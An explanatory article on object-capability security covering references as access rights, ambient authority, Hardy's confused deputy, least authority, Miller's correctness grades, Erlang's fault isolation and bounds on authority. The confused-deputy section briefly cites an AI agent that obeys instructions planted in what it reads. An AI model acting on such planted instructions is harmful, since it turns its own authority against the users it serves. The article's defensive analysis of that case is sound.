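# Object-capability security: one treatment of software bugs and deliberate attacks

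## What is object-capability security?

Object-capability security is a way of controlling what a running program can do to the files, devices and other programs around it. A program can affect only the things it holds a reference to. It can get a reference only by starting out with it, creating the thing itself, or receiving the reference from a program that already had it. References are also how one piece of code ordinarily uses another in a modern programming language. The references therefore serve as the access rights, and the approach needs no separate table of who may do what.

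Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed the idea for operating systems in the mid-1960s. *Robust Composition* (Miller 2006), a doctoral dissertation at Johns Hopkins University, restated it as a single model for both operating systems and programming languages, and presented E, a language that follows the model. The dissertation starts from a problem that everyone who builds large software faces. People assemble programs from parts that strangers wrote, and whatever lets two parts cooperate usually also lets one wreck the other, through a bug or a deliberate attack.

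### Alice, Bob and Carol

An object consists of code and private state. The state is mostly references to other objects, and the code determines how the object responds to messages. A message is a request that names an operation and may carry references as arguments. A reference is an unforgeable pointer that lets its holder send messages to the object it points to.

Writers in this field give objects human names. Suppose that Alice is one component of a word processor, Bob is a component that drives a printer, and Carol is a document. Alice's code contains this line:

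`bob.print(carol)`

When the computer executes the line, it looks up `bob` and `carol` among Alice's own variables and finds a reference to Bob and a reference to Carol. It sends the message `print` along the reference to Bob, with a copy of the reference to Carol inside. Bob's code can then send messages to Carol, for example to fetch the text of the first page, which it could not do before. The line works only because Alice already held both references. A component that lacked either one could not send this message. The name `carol` stays in Alice's code, and Bob's code doesn't need it.

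Bob can now use Carol, but only through the operations that Carol's code provides. Encapsulation means that an object's internal state can be reached only through the object's own code. If Carol is a document that keeps a record of deleted passages, and its code has no operation that returns them, Bob cannot get them. Programmers adopted encapsulation for reasons that had little to do with security. Whoever writes Carol's code can assume that no other code is making conflicting changes to the same data, and so has far fewer cases to consider.

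All of this is ordinary object-oriented programming. It becomes access control when Bob has no other way to reach Carol. In C++, code can convert an integer into a pointer, so a component that guessed the right address could reach the document without Alice's help. An object-capability language prevents this. A reference then both designates a particular object and permits its holder to use it, two functions that most systems separate. A reference that does both is called a capability. Plain data is not a capability, as Miller points out. Any program that can compute the number 7 can have it, and the same is true of a secret key, which is just a longer number.

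In this example, Bob can use every public operation of the document for as long as it keeps the reference. Alice cannot take the reference back, but Alice's code could instead have sent Bob an intermediary object that can be switched off.

### Access lists and ambient authority

Most computers decide such questions by asking who is making the request. An access-control list, as Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define it, is a list of the principals who may use some object. A principal is whatever the system grants rights to, in practice usually a user account. The permission bits on a Unix file are a compressed list of this kind, as Heiser (2025), in *Object Capabilities*, a university lecture, explains. They record whether the file's owner, the file's group and everybody else may read, write or execute it. When a program tries to open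 the file, the system compares the user identity attached to the program with those bits. (The administrator's account gets through regardless.)

The comparison ignores what the program is for and what the user has just asked it to do. A program under such a system has ambient authority, which is power it gets from whoever runs it, without anyone granting it for the task. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines the term as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens or stays shut depending on who walks up to it. The Unix call `open()` works this way. The calling program supplies a file name but no credentials, and the call either succeeds or fails.

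Capabilities and access-control lists differ in how permissions can change and in how programs name files. Both can be read from a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, and cells that list what each user or program may do to each file. A column is an access-control list, and a row is a list of capabilities. People who meet both schemes in a textbook often conclude that they are equivalent. Miller and colleagues call this a myth because the table omits both differences. It does not record the rules for changing the cells, and small differences in those rules have large effects on security. It also does not record how a program specifies which file it means. A capability already identifies the file, but an access-control list is stored with the file and identifies users, so a program needs a separate way to name the file, such as a path in a shared directory.

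Lists also lead designers to make coarse distinctions. Somebody has to keep the names on each list up to date, which is manageable for user accounts but very awkward for processes or objects that appear and vanish all the time. Systems therefore usually treat every program a user starts as if it were the user.

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves a version of the difference for a small formal language. It gives the language two sets of execution rules that enforce the same policy about who may write to what. The access-control rules let code obtain a reference it has no right to write through and stop it only when it tries to write, while the capability rules stop it from obtaining the reference. The access-control rules allow every step that the capability rules allow, and some that they don't. The paper's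 capability rules check every value against an explicit policy, which a plain object-capability language doesn't do, so the theorem supports the informal argument but is not quite the same.

The common comparison of a capability to a key or a ticket is also misleading. The owner of a key can give a copy to anyone, but Alice can share her reference to Carol only with objects that Alice already has a reference to.

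### Two ways to copy a file

Miller shows what is at stake with two Unix commands that do the same job:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

Each command copies the contents of `foo.txt` into `bar.txt`. They differ in what the shell, the program that reads the user's typed commands, passes on.

When a user runs `cp`, the shell passes it two file names as strings, and `cp` calls the operating system to open those files. Because the user could have typed any names, `cp` must already be able to read and write every file in the user's file system to do its job.

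In the command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell interprets `<` and `>` and opens both files itself. It then gives `cat` two file descriptors, which are numbers that refer to open files in a table the operating system keeps for each process. `cat` reads from one and writes to the other, so it needs no access to the file system beyond the right to read `foo.txt` and the right to write `bar.txt`.

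Suppose an attacker has tampered with both programs on a system that gives each one only the access it needs. The altered `cp` could still erase everything the user owns. The altered `cat` could corrupt `bar.txt` but could not reach the rest of the user's files.

Actual Unix systems run both programs with all of the user's authority, so typing `cat` in place of `cp` protects nobody. The comparison is about how much authority a designer could take away from each program before it stopped working. A designer could take away almost none from `cp`, and Miller regards the case as hopeless for both security and reliability. Unix file descriptors are already close to capabilities, but Miller and colleagues note that an access-control list controls the channel through which one process sends a descriptor to another.

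Programming languages mostly work like `cat`. When Alice runs `bob.print(carol)`, the computer resolves the name `carol` on Alice's side and sends Bob the result. Turning such a language into an object-capability language therefore largely means removing the places where code can still turn a bare name into access.

### The confused deputy

Names cause another problem besides requiring excess authority. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he describes as a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He already thought capabilities "neat and tidy", and this episode convinced him that they were necessary.

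1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could give the name of a file to receive debugging output.
2. The staff wanted to know which features of the language people used, so they made the compiler write statistics to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.
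3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL.
4. A customer who had come to know that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had its license and opened the file. Debugging output replaced the billing records.

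The customer had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did and used that right on the customer's behalf. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the license from the staff, and it could not indicate which one it was using when it asked to open a file.

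Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds problems with all of them. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory, and the directory had no such name when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one arrived. The code for writing debugging output had been correct until the staff granted the license, a decision made elsewhere.

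Tymshare fixed the problem by adding a system call that let the compiler choose between its license and the customer's authority before opening a file. This worked for the compiler, but other applications soon needed to choose among more than two sources of authority, and programs also needed authority over things other than files. Meanwhile, the rule for when a program could open a file had grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

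With capabilities, the staff give the compiler a reference to the statistics file when they install it, and the customer passes in a reference to the file that should receive the debugging output. The compiler uses the staff's reference to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output, and it handles no file names. Knowing the name (SYSX)BILL therefore doesn't let a customer direct the output to the billing file. The customer would need a reference to that file, and a customer who had one could overwrite the file without the compiler.

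The fault still occurs in systems that came after timesharing. Rajani and colleagues count cross-site request forgery as a present-day case, in which a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in. An AI agent that obeys instructions planted in what it reads also fits the description.

Passing references does not stop a deputy from making mistakes. The repaired compiler legitimately holds two references. If a bug in its code sends the debugging output to the statistics file, the system will carry out the write, because the compiler is authorized to make it. Miller and colleagues say that a program has to keep track of what each of its references is for, and that a program that simply tries all its references until one works is at risk even without ambient authority.

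A programmer can also deliberately recreate the confused deputy vulnerability in a capability system. In *Confused deputy*, a mailing-list discussion, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved the vulnerability impossible in such a system. William Leslie answered that it is possible if the deputy keeps its own capabilities in a table and lets the client choose one. Mark Miller, answering Karp, said that a deputy is safe from the attack if capabilities are its only means of designating things, but that many normal deputies do not meet such a strict condition. His looser rule of thumb is that a deputy is probably safe if it does no rights amplification, meaning that it never combines references to obtain access that none of them gives alone.

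Rajani and colleagues give a formal and less favourable account of what capabilities prevent. In their examples, the deputy already holds a reference to something sensitive and the attacker influences what it writes there, as when a web server copies a visitor's text into a protected database. Capabilities give no protection, since nobody passed a reference that they should not have had. Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities suffice if the deputy never starts out with such a reference and cannot find one in memory, but they concede that this restriction makes a language useless for almost all practical purposes. How bad this result is depends on the definition of a confused deputy. Theirs covers any influence over a protected value that the programmer has not marked as intended. Passing references does prevent Hardy's case, in which the outsider chose the target.

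### Least authority

The principle of least authority holds that each component should get only the authority its job needs. Miller's example is the card game Solitaire. It needs some processor time and memory, a window to draw in, the user's clicks and keystrokes, and one file for saving the score. On an ordinary operating system, it can also delete any file the user can delete, search the user's email for things worth selling, and use the machine to forward spam. Solitaire probably does none of this, but an attacker who finds the right bug in it can make it do all three.

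The usual alternative is to run the game in a sealed compartment, where it is harmless but cannot save the score. As a compromise, some systems give a program a fixed list of rights, written before it starts, but nobody knows in advance which file the user will pick. *The Structure of Authority* (2005) makes this its central argument, holding that people can tell how much authority is adequate for a request only when someone makes it. With the `cat` command, for example, the user names the files to copy, which also identifies the files the program needs, so the shell can give the program access to exactly those files.

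The principle is related to an older one, "least privilege", which Saltzer and Schroeder listed among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wrote that it mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but also makes improper uses of privilege less likely. Miller prefers the word "authority" because it is unclear what they meant by "privilege". It could mean only what a program can reach directly, or everything it can bring about, including through other programs that act for it.

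Object-capability security is based on the claim that references can serve as a program's entire access control system, provided that objects have no other way to affect one another. A programmer can then limit the damage from both a component's bugs and its author's malice by giving the component only the references it needs for its task.

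## Why does it treat bugs and attacks alike?

Encapsulation began as a remedy for accidents. In the 1960s programmers divided large tasks into procedures, but any procedure could change data that the others used. One programmer might write code that expected a list of names in alphabetical order, while a colleague's procedure added names at the end. Each procedure looked correct to its author, but the program failed. Miller describes a program as a plan that rests on assumptions, and a failure like this as one plan upsetting the assumptions of another.

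David Parnas published the best-known remedy in 1972, in *On the Criteria to be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. Programmers had often divided systems into one module for each stage of the work. Parnas favoured dividing them by data, so that each module would manage some of the data and hide the details from the other modules, a practice known as information hiding. If one module handles the list of names and the others only send it requests, only that module can put the list out of order. Its programmer can also change how the names are stored without telling anyone else.

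This worked as long as programmers kept to it. In *A History of CLU*, Liskov (1992) recalls thinking that readers would find the papers on modularity, including her own, hard to apply. From late 1972 she developed the abstract data type, a set of objects together with the only operations that other code may use on them. A type for sets of integers might have operations to insert a number, delete one and count the members. Other code cannot tell whether the set keeps its numbers in an array or a linked list. CLU was the first working language with direct support for such types, and it enforced the rule that other code could use only their operations.

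Liskov explains that without enforcement, a complete proof that a module works has to cover the whole program, because code anywhere might tamper with the module's data. When the compiler rules out such code, the rest of the proof only has to cover the module itself, though programmers give up some local freedom in exchange.

Parnas wanted to hide a module's source code from programmers working on other modules, so that they could not write anything that depended on its details. Liskov thought this too extreme, because programmers benefit from reading each other's code, and enforced encapsulation makes that safer. Miller applies the same preference to security in a later essay, *A Taxonomy of Security Issues for understanding language-based security and modularity*, where he holds that protection against unwanted changes should never depend on keeping a secret. Even code written with exact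 knowledge of how a JavaScript system lays out objects in memory cannot forge a reference to one.

### Security as extreme modularity

Miller's dissertation has a table with the title "Security as Extreme Modularity". It pairs habits of good object-oriented programming with rules for programming with capabilities, each rule being a stricter form of the habit. Five of the ten pairs show the pattern:

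| Programming habit | Capability rule | What the rule adds |
|---|---|---|
| Information hiding | Least authority | It limits what a component can do, as well as what it needs to know |
| Omit needless coupling | Omit needless vulnerability | It counts harm that a component could do, even if it never has |
| Assert preconditions | Validate inputs | The check stays in the finished program and refuses bad requests |
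| Avoid global variables | Forbid mutable static state | No component can change data that every other component can reach |
| Lexical naming | No global namespaces | Knowing a name gives no access by itself |

An assertion is a check that a programmer writes to catch mistakes, often only during development. In lexical naming, the text around a piece of code determines what its names refer to.

In *Expressing Security Constraints using capabilities*, the slides of a 2010 talk, Miller sums up the connection as "Vulnerability is a form of dependency". If one module can damage another, the second works only as long as the first does not damage it, whether or not either author thought about it. Miller also gives the table new column headings, "Protect object from world" for the habits and "Protect world from object" for the rules. These headings show a difference that the word "extreme" hides.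 Encapsulation, as Parnas and Liskov used it, keeps other code away from an object's data but doesn't stop the object from deleting the user's files. Least authority limits the damage an object can do to everything else, so it is partly a new requirement and not only a stricter version of an old one.

The same repair can often prevent both a bug and an attack. In *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps*, a 2026 lecture, Van Cutsem describes a program that shares a message log with two modules, Alice and Bob. Alice should only write to the log and Bob should only read it. However, `read` returns the log's own list of messages, so Bob can erase everything with `log.read().length = 0`. Bob does this maliciously in the lecture, but a careless author could also delete messages by shortening the list to display the ten latest. If `read` returns a copy of the list, neither the attack nor the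 mistake can harm the log this way.

Miller reports that several people who learned the capability rules kept following them even in programs where security did not matter, because the code was more modular and easier to maintain. He acknowledges in his dissertation that these reports are anecdotal. The evidence for older programming habits is not much stronger. Liskov writes that no study has convincingly shown her methodology to be better than others, and she doubts that anyone could run a controlled experiment that would.

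### The argument

The case for treating bugs and attacks alike has three premises:

1. Bugs and attacks both do damage through interference, in which one component causes an effect that another component's author assumed would not happen. A bug interferes by accident and an attack interferes on purpose.
2. A boundary that makes an effect impossible does so whatever the cause.
3. Anything that a component could do on purpose, it could also do by accident.

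A boundary that rules out every accident of some kind therefore also rules out every attack of that kind, and vice versa, so a guarantee against either requires the same boundary.

Miller argues this most fully in the essay about programs that leak secrets through the time they take to run. A program may leak by mistake or vary its timing to send a signal. Miller grants that partial defences work much better against accidental leaks. But complete protection is equally hard in both cases, because intention affects only how likely a behaviour is, not whether it is possible.

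The premise that anything deliberate could also be accidental is a claim about possibility. A program is a string of characters, so a careless author could in principle write any program that a malicious author could, however unlikely that is. Morris (1973) reached a similar view in *Protection in Programming Languages*, three decades before the dissertation. He wanted programmers to be able to prove that a piece of code works by looking only at that piece, so he counted only those properties that hold whatever program surrounds it. Such a proof covers every possible surrounding program, regardless of who wrote it or why. Morris concluded that programmers may as well treat an undebugged program as the work of "a malicious enemy", even when one person wrote all the programs involved.

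He also showed why a boundary can be better than a check. Suppose a module represents a set of numbers as a sorted list so that it can find a number quickly by halving the search range at each step. If other code can give the module an unsorted list, the module has to verify the order first. That means looking at every number, so it might as well search for the number at the same time. If only the module can create or change these lists, it can skip the verification and keep the fast search.

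In practice, an accidental bug can also enable a deliberate attack. Miller points out that programmers know they wrote yesterday's code without malice, yet cannot be sure that it will never act maliciously, since an attacker may find a flaw in it and take control. Classifying components as trusted or untrusted by their authors' motives would wrongly label such code as trusted.

### Reliance and four grades of correctness

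Working out what a boundary protects requires knowing which components depend on which. In Miller's terms, one component relies on another if its own correct behaviour is allowed to depend on the other's. A component's reliance set is everything it relies on. This always includes the platform, which is the language implementation and everything beneath it, because a program can't count correctly on a machine that adds incorrectly. Miller avoids the word "trust" here because whether one component is vulnerable to another doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the other.

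A component is correct if it does what its specification requires. Most specifications are informal and many exist only in a programmer's head, so Miller divides each one into a purpose and a set of hazards, which are the cases where the component may fail to serve its purpose. Components differ in how much they depend on others behaving well. In the table below, a client is any component that sends requests to the one in question, and an address space is the memory shared by code in the same process.

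| Grade | When a well-behaved client gets correct service |
|---|---|
| Conventional correctness | If all other code in the address space is correct |
| Cooperative correctness | If all the other clients also follow the rules |
| Defensive consistency | Whenever it gets service at all, whatever the other clients do |
| Defensive correctness | Always, whatever the other clients do |

Each grade is conditional on the component's reliance set working. In Miller's example, one visitor to a web server can make it show wrong pages to other visitors. Most people would call that a bug in the server, so they expect defensive correctness of it. But if the visitor does it by breaking into the operating system and replacing a file, the fault lies with the operating system, which the server was entitled to rely on.

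The two defensive grades treat bugs and attacks alike because "whatever the other clients do" covers every effect that those clients have the authority to cause, whether by mistake or through malice. Least authority therefore helps, because a component whose clients can do less has fewer cases to guard against.

### One counter, three times

Miller illustrates the grades with a counter that reports how often other code has called it. In C it takes two lines:

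`static int count = 0;`

`int incr() { return count += 1; }`

These lines contain no errors, but other C code in the same address space can overwrite the stored count, or even the instructions of `incr`. If any of that code writes through a bad pointer, the language definition permits anything to happen, so a fault can immediately spread through the whole program and leave no trace. The counter is conventionally correct, and its reliance set includes all the code in the program.

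In plain Java, the counter is an object with a private variable `count` and the same one-line operation. Because Java is memory-safe, code cannot access memory it has no reference to, so the attacks and accidents possible in C cannot affect the count. Two hazards remain. A Java integer goes no higher than 2,147,483,647, and the next call after that returns −2,147,483,648. Two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) may also call the counter together. Both might read 7, add one and store 8, so two calls raise the count by only one. The counter is cooperatively correct, meaning it works for everyone provided that nobody calls it too often and everybody calls it from the same thread.

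The checked Java version removes both hazards. The keyword `synchronized` makes one thread wait until another has finished. Before adding, the code checks whether `count + 1` would be negative. If so, it throws an exception to tell the caller that the request failed. A client can still call the counter two billion times, after which nobody can use it. But the counter never gives any client a wrong number, so it is defensively consistent. Callers do have to leave their own data in a valid state when a request fails.

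Suppose a hundred components share one counter. With the plain Java version, each relies on the counter and on the other 99, because any of them can push the count past its limit and make the next answer wrong for everybody. Corruption can thus spread from one client through the counter to all the others. With the checked version, a component relies only on the counter and the platform for correct answers. A broken counter can still corrupt its clients, since they compute with whatever it returns, but a broken client can no longer make the counter return wrong answers. In a system built from such components, Miller writes, corruption spreads "to a good approximation" only from providers to their clients. This result is weaker for objects that are each other's clients, because each is also a provider to the other.

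Defensive correctness would also require that no client can stop the service. Miller considers that individual objects in most memory-safe languages cannot meet this requirement, because ordinary operations use memory and any object can use up the memory that the others need.

### Guarantees and odds

The argument is about what is possible. Much of reliability engineering deals with what is probable, and there the two cases separate.

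A checksum is a short number that a sender computes from a message and transmits with it. The receiver computes the number again and rejects the message if the two differ. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a message scrambled at random by noise on the line will match by chance about once in four billion cases, which is good enough for many purposes. The same checksum gives no protection against an attacker who can change the message, because that attacker can usually replace the checksum too. Even if the checksum is out of reach, the arithmetic of a common type, CRC-32, is simple enough for the attacker to work out four bytes that make an altered message match.

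This doesn't refute the argument, because a checksum never made undetected corruption impossible and so was never a boundary in the required sense. It does refute Miller's looser claim in the essay that it is no coincidence that mechanisms effective against bugs are effective against attacks. That claim is true of memory safety and encapsulation but false of checksums. The dissertation more carefully says that assertions and similar habits make programs stop soon after an accidental error, but that it is unclear how much they protect against malice.

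Redundancy has the same weakness. Suppose three computers do the same calculation and the majority answer wins. If each independently goes wrong once in a thousand runs, two or more will go wrong together about three times in a million. But if all three run the same program, an attacker who finds one input that breaks it can use that input to break all three. An ordinary bug in the program can also make them fail together, though normal inputs may rarely trigger it. Testing has a similar weakness. A fault triggered by one input in a billion may never affect honest users, but an attacker will look for that input.

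Probability estimates can hold against an attacker when the defender supplies the randomness. Cryptographers do this by replacing the checksum with a code that depends on a secret key. Unless someone steals the key or finds a flaw in the method, an attacker can only guess the code. This protection requires a secret and a mechanism designed to resist an adversary, which good engineering against noise does not provide.

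### Erlang, a system built for faults

Erlang is a programming language that Ericsson used for telephone switches. An Erlang program consists of many processes, each with its own private state, which communicate only by sending messages. Erlang's *Secure Coding Guidelines* treat program bugs, such as writing to a closed file, as the most awkward errors to handle, because the faulty code may have left part of the program in an invalid state. Isolation confines the damage to one process, which a supervisor process can restart. Miller credits Ericsson's switches with 99.999 per cent availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year, and says this demonstrates robustness well beyond anything achieved with E.

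The official Erlang documentation on connecting several machines uses "security" to mean protection against accidental misuse rather than malice, for example preventing a node from joining the wrong cluster. A node is one running copy of the Erlang system, and a cluster is a group of connected nodes. Nodes identify themselves with a shared value called a cookie. Cookies work well against mistakes because two clusters are unlikely to have the same one by accident. But the default random cookie is not very hard to predict, and once connected, the nodes exchange data unencrypted. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *Distribution Protocol and EPMD* adds that cookies give no protection against an attacker who intercepts and alters the traffic, and that an attacker who compromises one node has compromised them all.

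Much the same is true within a single node. According to the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *Sandboxing untrusted code*, code running anywhere in a node has almost unlimited access to the Erlang system and to the machine's interface, so nobody can safely confine an untrusted process there. The foundation recommends running untrusted code in a separate embedded language such as Lua. Miller thought in 2006 that Erlang seemed to follow the object-capability rules, because a process needs an unforgeable identifier to send a message to another process. That now looks too generous, because any Erlang code can call built-in functions that list the identifiers of all the processes on its node and kill a process by its identifier.

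In Erlang, some kinds of interference between processes are impossible, while others are only unlikely. A process can't overwrite another's private state, whether by accident or on purpose. But it can list other processes and kill them, and the only safeguard against a buggy process doing this is that programmers seldom write such code by mistake. Relying on that is reasonable when one company writes all the code, but it offers no protection once an attacker can run their own.

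Ericsson reached a very high standard of reliability without security-grade boundaries, which counts against the stronger claim, sometimes drawn from the argument, that reliable software needs them. A guarantee against every possible accident covers many that will never happen, and a team that can estimate failure rates may reasonably spend its money on the likely ones. The reply is that these estimates stop being valid once the code includes parts from strangers or receives input from them, since outside libraries can carry attacks as well as bugs. The extra cost of the stronger boundary may also be modest in a language that already enforces memory safety and encapsulation.

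Reliability research also treats accidents and malice together. A Byzantine fault is any misbehaviour by a component, including sending false information to other components. Engineers who design for such faults run several copies of a service so that the correct copies can outvote the rest. Miller's "arbitrary" clients would count as Byzantine, but the dissertation avoids the term because Byzantine fault research aims to keep a service running despite bad participants, while capability boundaries limit the damage a bad participant can do. Miller recommends using both replication and capability boundaries.

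The two fields can also require opposite behavior from a component when something goes wrong. The checked counter stops returning values once it reaches its limit, which protects its clients from wrong numbers but also lets any one of them shut it down for the rest. Miller calls E inappropriate for systems that must keep running even if their answers are slightly off, and for systems that can tolerate neither errors nor interruptions.

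## How does the graph of references control access?

A boundary can make an effect impossible only if fixed rules govern how one component can affect another. Miller sets out these rules in the middle chapters of his dissertation. He treats a running program as a graph in which objects are points and references are arrows between them. Objects affect one another only by sending messages along the arrows, so what a component can do depends on which arrows exist and how new ones appear.

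### Objects, code and state

Most objects in the model are instances, which combine code and state, as Alice and Bob do. The state maps indexes to references. An index is whatever the code uses to select a reference, such as a variable name in a programming language or a slot number in an operating system. All computation happens in reaction to messages. While an instance is reacting, its code can use the references in its state, the references in the incoming message, and any constants written into the code.

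Three kinds of object are primitive:

- **Data**, such as numbers and text, never change and give no access to anything else.
- **Devices** connect the program to the outside world. An object can affect a screen or a network only by sending a message to a device, and outside events reach an object only as messages from one.
- **Loaders** turn code, which is itself a form of data, into new instances.

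Capability systems differ in how they handle concurrency, storage and types, so Miller leaves these out of the model.

### Four ways to obtain a reference

If Bob holds a reference to Carol, it must have come from one of four sources:

1. **Initial conditions.** Bob already held the reference when the analysis begins.
2. **Parenthood.** Bob created Carol. At that moment Bob has the only reference to Carol.
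3. **Endowment.** Alice held a reference to Carol and created Bob with a copy of it in Bob's initial state.
4. **Introduction.** Alice held references to both Bob and Carol, and sent Bob a message containing the reference to Carol. The line `bob.print(carol)` does this.

Assignment is not on the list because it only drops or rearranges references that an object already has. The rules largely restate the "locality laws" that Carl Hewitt and Henry Baker wrote for an earlier model of computation.

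Miller sums up the consequence as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If two groups of objects have no references between them in either direction, they stay separate however many steps the program takes. A new object starts with a link to its creator and some of its creator's references, so it belongs to its creator's group and cannot join the two. An introduction between the groups would require an object with references into both, and that object would already connect them. If just one object connects two groups, its code controls what passes between them.

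Garbage collectors, which reclaim memory from objects a program can no longer use, already depend on this reasoning. Discarding an unreachable object is safe only because no code can create a reference to it from nothing.

### What a language must forbid

Each of these features would let code get around the four rules:

- **Forged pointers.** Code that can turn a number into a pointer needs no introduction.
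- **Access to another object's private state.** If Bob's code can read Alice's variables, it can take the reference to Carol without Alice sending it.
- **Mutable global state.** Alice can put a reference in a variable that all code shares, and Bob can pick it up there, although neither holds a reference to the other.
- **Names that carry authority.** In Java, code can name the standard `File` class and open a file by its path, although nobody passed it a reference to that file.

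Bill Frantz described a fix for ambient authority in Java's library in a 2015 mailing-list exchange about the paper by Miller and colleagues. If someone removes the parts that provide this authority, such as the file and network classes, something else has to supply their functions. E passes them to a program's main entry point when the program starts. To keep an E program off the network, the user starts it without a reference to the network.

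### Loader isolation

A constructor makes objects from code already in the program, but a plug-in brings new code, which has to enter through a loader. In Miller's model the call is `loader.load(code, state)`, and any name that the code uses but does not define gets its value from `state`. Suppose Alice loads a stranger's spelling checker with a state that maps `words` to a dictionary. If the checker's code also uses `network`, that name has no value, so the checker can't reach the network.

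Loader isolation means that newly loaded code starts with only the references its loader was given for it. Alice can then run code that nobody has inspected and withhold any access by leaving the corresponding reference out of `state`. Miller's test for this property compares a built-in loader with one written as an interpreter, an ordinary object that carries out the new code step by step using only the code, the state and the incoming message. The built-in loader is faster, but it must not let code do anything that the code could not do inside the interpreter.

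A loader breaks isolation when it connects what Miller calls magic names to sources of authority outside `state`. The harm depends on what the names provide. E's loader itself supplies values for a few names, including `true` and `false`, and Miller calls this "mostly harmless" because the values provide no authority.

Standard Java fails the test more seriously. Java programmers can write their own `ClassLoader`, which decides what class each imported name refers to. But a `ClassLoader` cannot override the names of certain system classes, some of which provide authority. Alice therefore cannot withhold those classes from code that it loads.

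Java also has mutable static variables, which belong to a class rather than to any one object. Miller first gives these as a reason for excluding Java, but later shows that they need not disqualify it. A class can be treated as an object whose state is its static variables. Whoever controls which classes the new code can name then also controls its access to those variables. The fixed system names can't be handled this way, so they are the stronger reason for excluding Java.

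Operating systems can fail in the same way. A Unix program that starts another cannot stop the new program from making system calls such as `open`, which give it access that the first program never passed on. In KeyKOS, a capability operating system, system calls only let a program send messages to objects it already has references to.

Miller also compares loader isolation to a condition that Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg stated for hardware in 1974. They stated that supervising software can give each program its own simulated copy of the machine if every instruction that affects or senses anything outside the program's own memory and registers hands control to the supervisor. An instruction that affects or senses something outside them without handing over control works like a magic name.

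### Permission and authority

Suppose Alice can write to the Unix password file, `/etc/passwd`. Bob has no reference to the file but can send messages to Alice, whose code writes whatever text Bob asks for. Bob lacks permission to write to the file, which would mean direct access, but has the authority to write to it through Alice. If a programmer changed Alice's code to refuse Bob's requests, Bob would lose this authority even though every reference stayed the same.

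In *Permity*, a mailing-list thread about the two words, Alan Karp answered Nicol (2026) with a more familiar example. Only an administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that contains a site's home page, but the server sends the contents to anyone who visits the site. Someone who looked only at the permissions might wrongly think the file was a good place to keep secrets.

Checking only permissions can mislead even if nobody makes a mistake. In 1984, Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone with permission to access a given object. Miller points out that the list would omit anyone who has access through an intermediary. Alice might have set up the intermediary to restrict what Bob could do, which is good practice but would make the officer's list incomplete.

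In the thread, Matt Rice objected to the word "authority" because it can suggest that somebody approved the effect, and nobody authorises what a confused deputy does for an attacker. He preferred "ability". Miller kept the established words, and used "authority" to include effects that nobody intended to allow. He said that the difficulty is in teaching the distinction, whatever it is called, and compared the confusion to the long period when scientists had one concept for heat and temperature.

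### Bounds on what Bob can affect

Before adding a reference, a programmer would like to know everything that it could eventually let Bob affect. Miller defines several sets that help to answer this:

| Symbol | What the set contains | How useful it is |
|---|---|---|
| CP, current permissions | Objects that Bob has references to now | Easy to read off, but misses later and indirect access |
| EP, eventual permissions | Objects that Bob will at some time have references to | Hard to compute, and still misses indirect access |
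| EA, eventual authority | Objects that Bob will be able to affect, directly or through others | Answers the question, but computing it exactly is infeasible |
| BA, behavioural bound on authority | Objects that Bob might affect, given the references and the known behaviour of some objects | Safe, and often precise enough |
| TA, topological bound on authority | Objects that Bob might affect, given only the references | Safe and easy to compute, but often much too large |

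The three sets for authority satisfy EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA, so a file outside TA is also outside EA, and Bob can never affect it. Bob may or may not be able to affect a file inside TA. Knowing how some of the objects behave can settle more cases. Miller defines matching bounds on permission, BP and TP, but a file's absence from these proves less, because Bob might still affect it through someone else. All the bounds ignore side channels and covert channels.

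As an example, consider six objects in an office program. Bob is a plug-in from a stranger, Alice keeps a journal of events, Dave sends email, and Erin calculates the payroll. Journal and Contacts are files. The program has four references:

- Bob → Alice
- Alice → Journal
- Alice → Dave
- Dave → Contacts

An analyst who knows only the references has to assume that any object might do anything the rules allow. Bob can send Alice a request, with a reference to an object that should receive the answer. Alice could answer with references to Journal and Dave, and Bob could then ask Dave for Contacts in the same way. TP and TA therefore both contain Alice, Journal, Dave and Contacts. Erin is in neither set, whatever code the six objects run, because no chain of references links Erin to the others. The direction of an arrow does not matter for this calculation, since a request can carry a reference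 one way and its answer can carry one back.

Suppose we know Alice's code. She has one operation, `note(text)`, which accepts only text, adds it to the end of Journal and returns nothing. Alice also asks Dave to send a fixed greeting each morning, whatever Bob has done. Bob can't get a reference from Alice, so BP contains only Alice. BA contains Alice and Journal. It no longer contains Dave and Contacts, even though nobody has inspected Dave's code, because nothing Bob does changes the messages that Dave receives.

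A programmer now adds one line of code that makes Alice ask Dave to email the user when Journal is full. The references stay the same, and Bob still can't get any new ones. But Bob can fill Journal, which makes Alice send Dave a message. As far as the analyst knows, Dave might respond by erasing Contacts, so both Dave and Contacts return to BA.

| Object | From references alone | Alice's code known | Alice reports a full journal |
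|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob has a reference | Bob has a reference | Bob has a reference |
| Journal | Bob might get a reference | Bob can add text | Bob can add text |
| Dave | Bob might get a reference | No effect | Bob can trigger a message |
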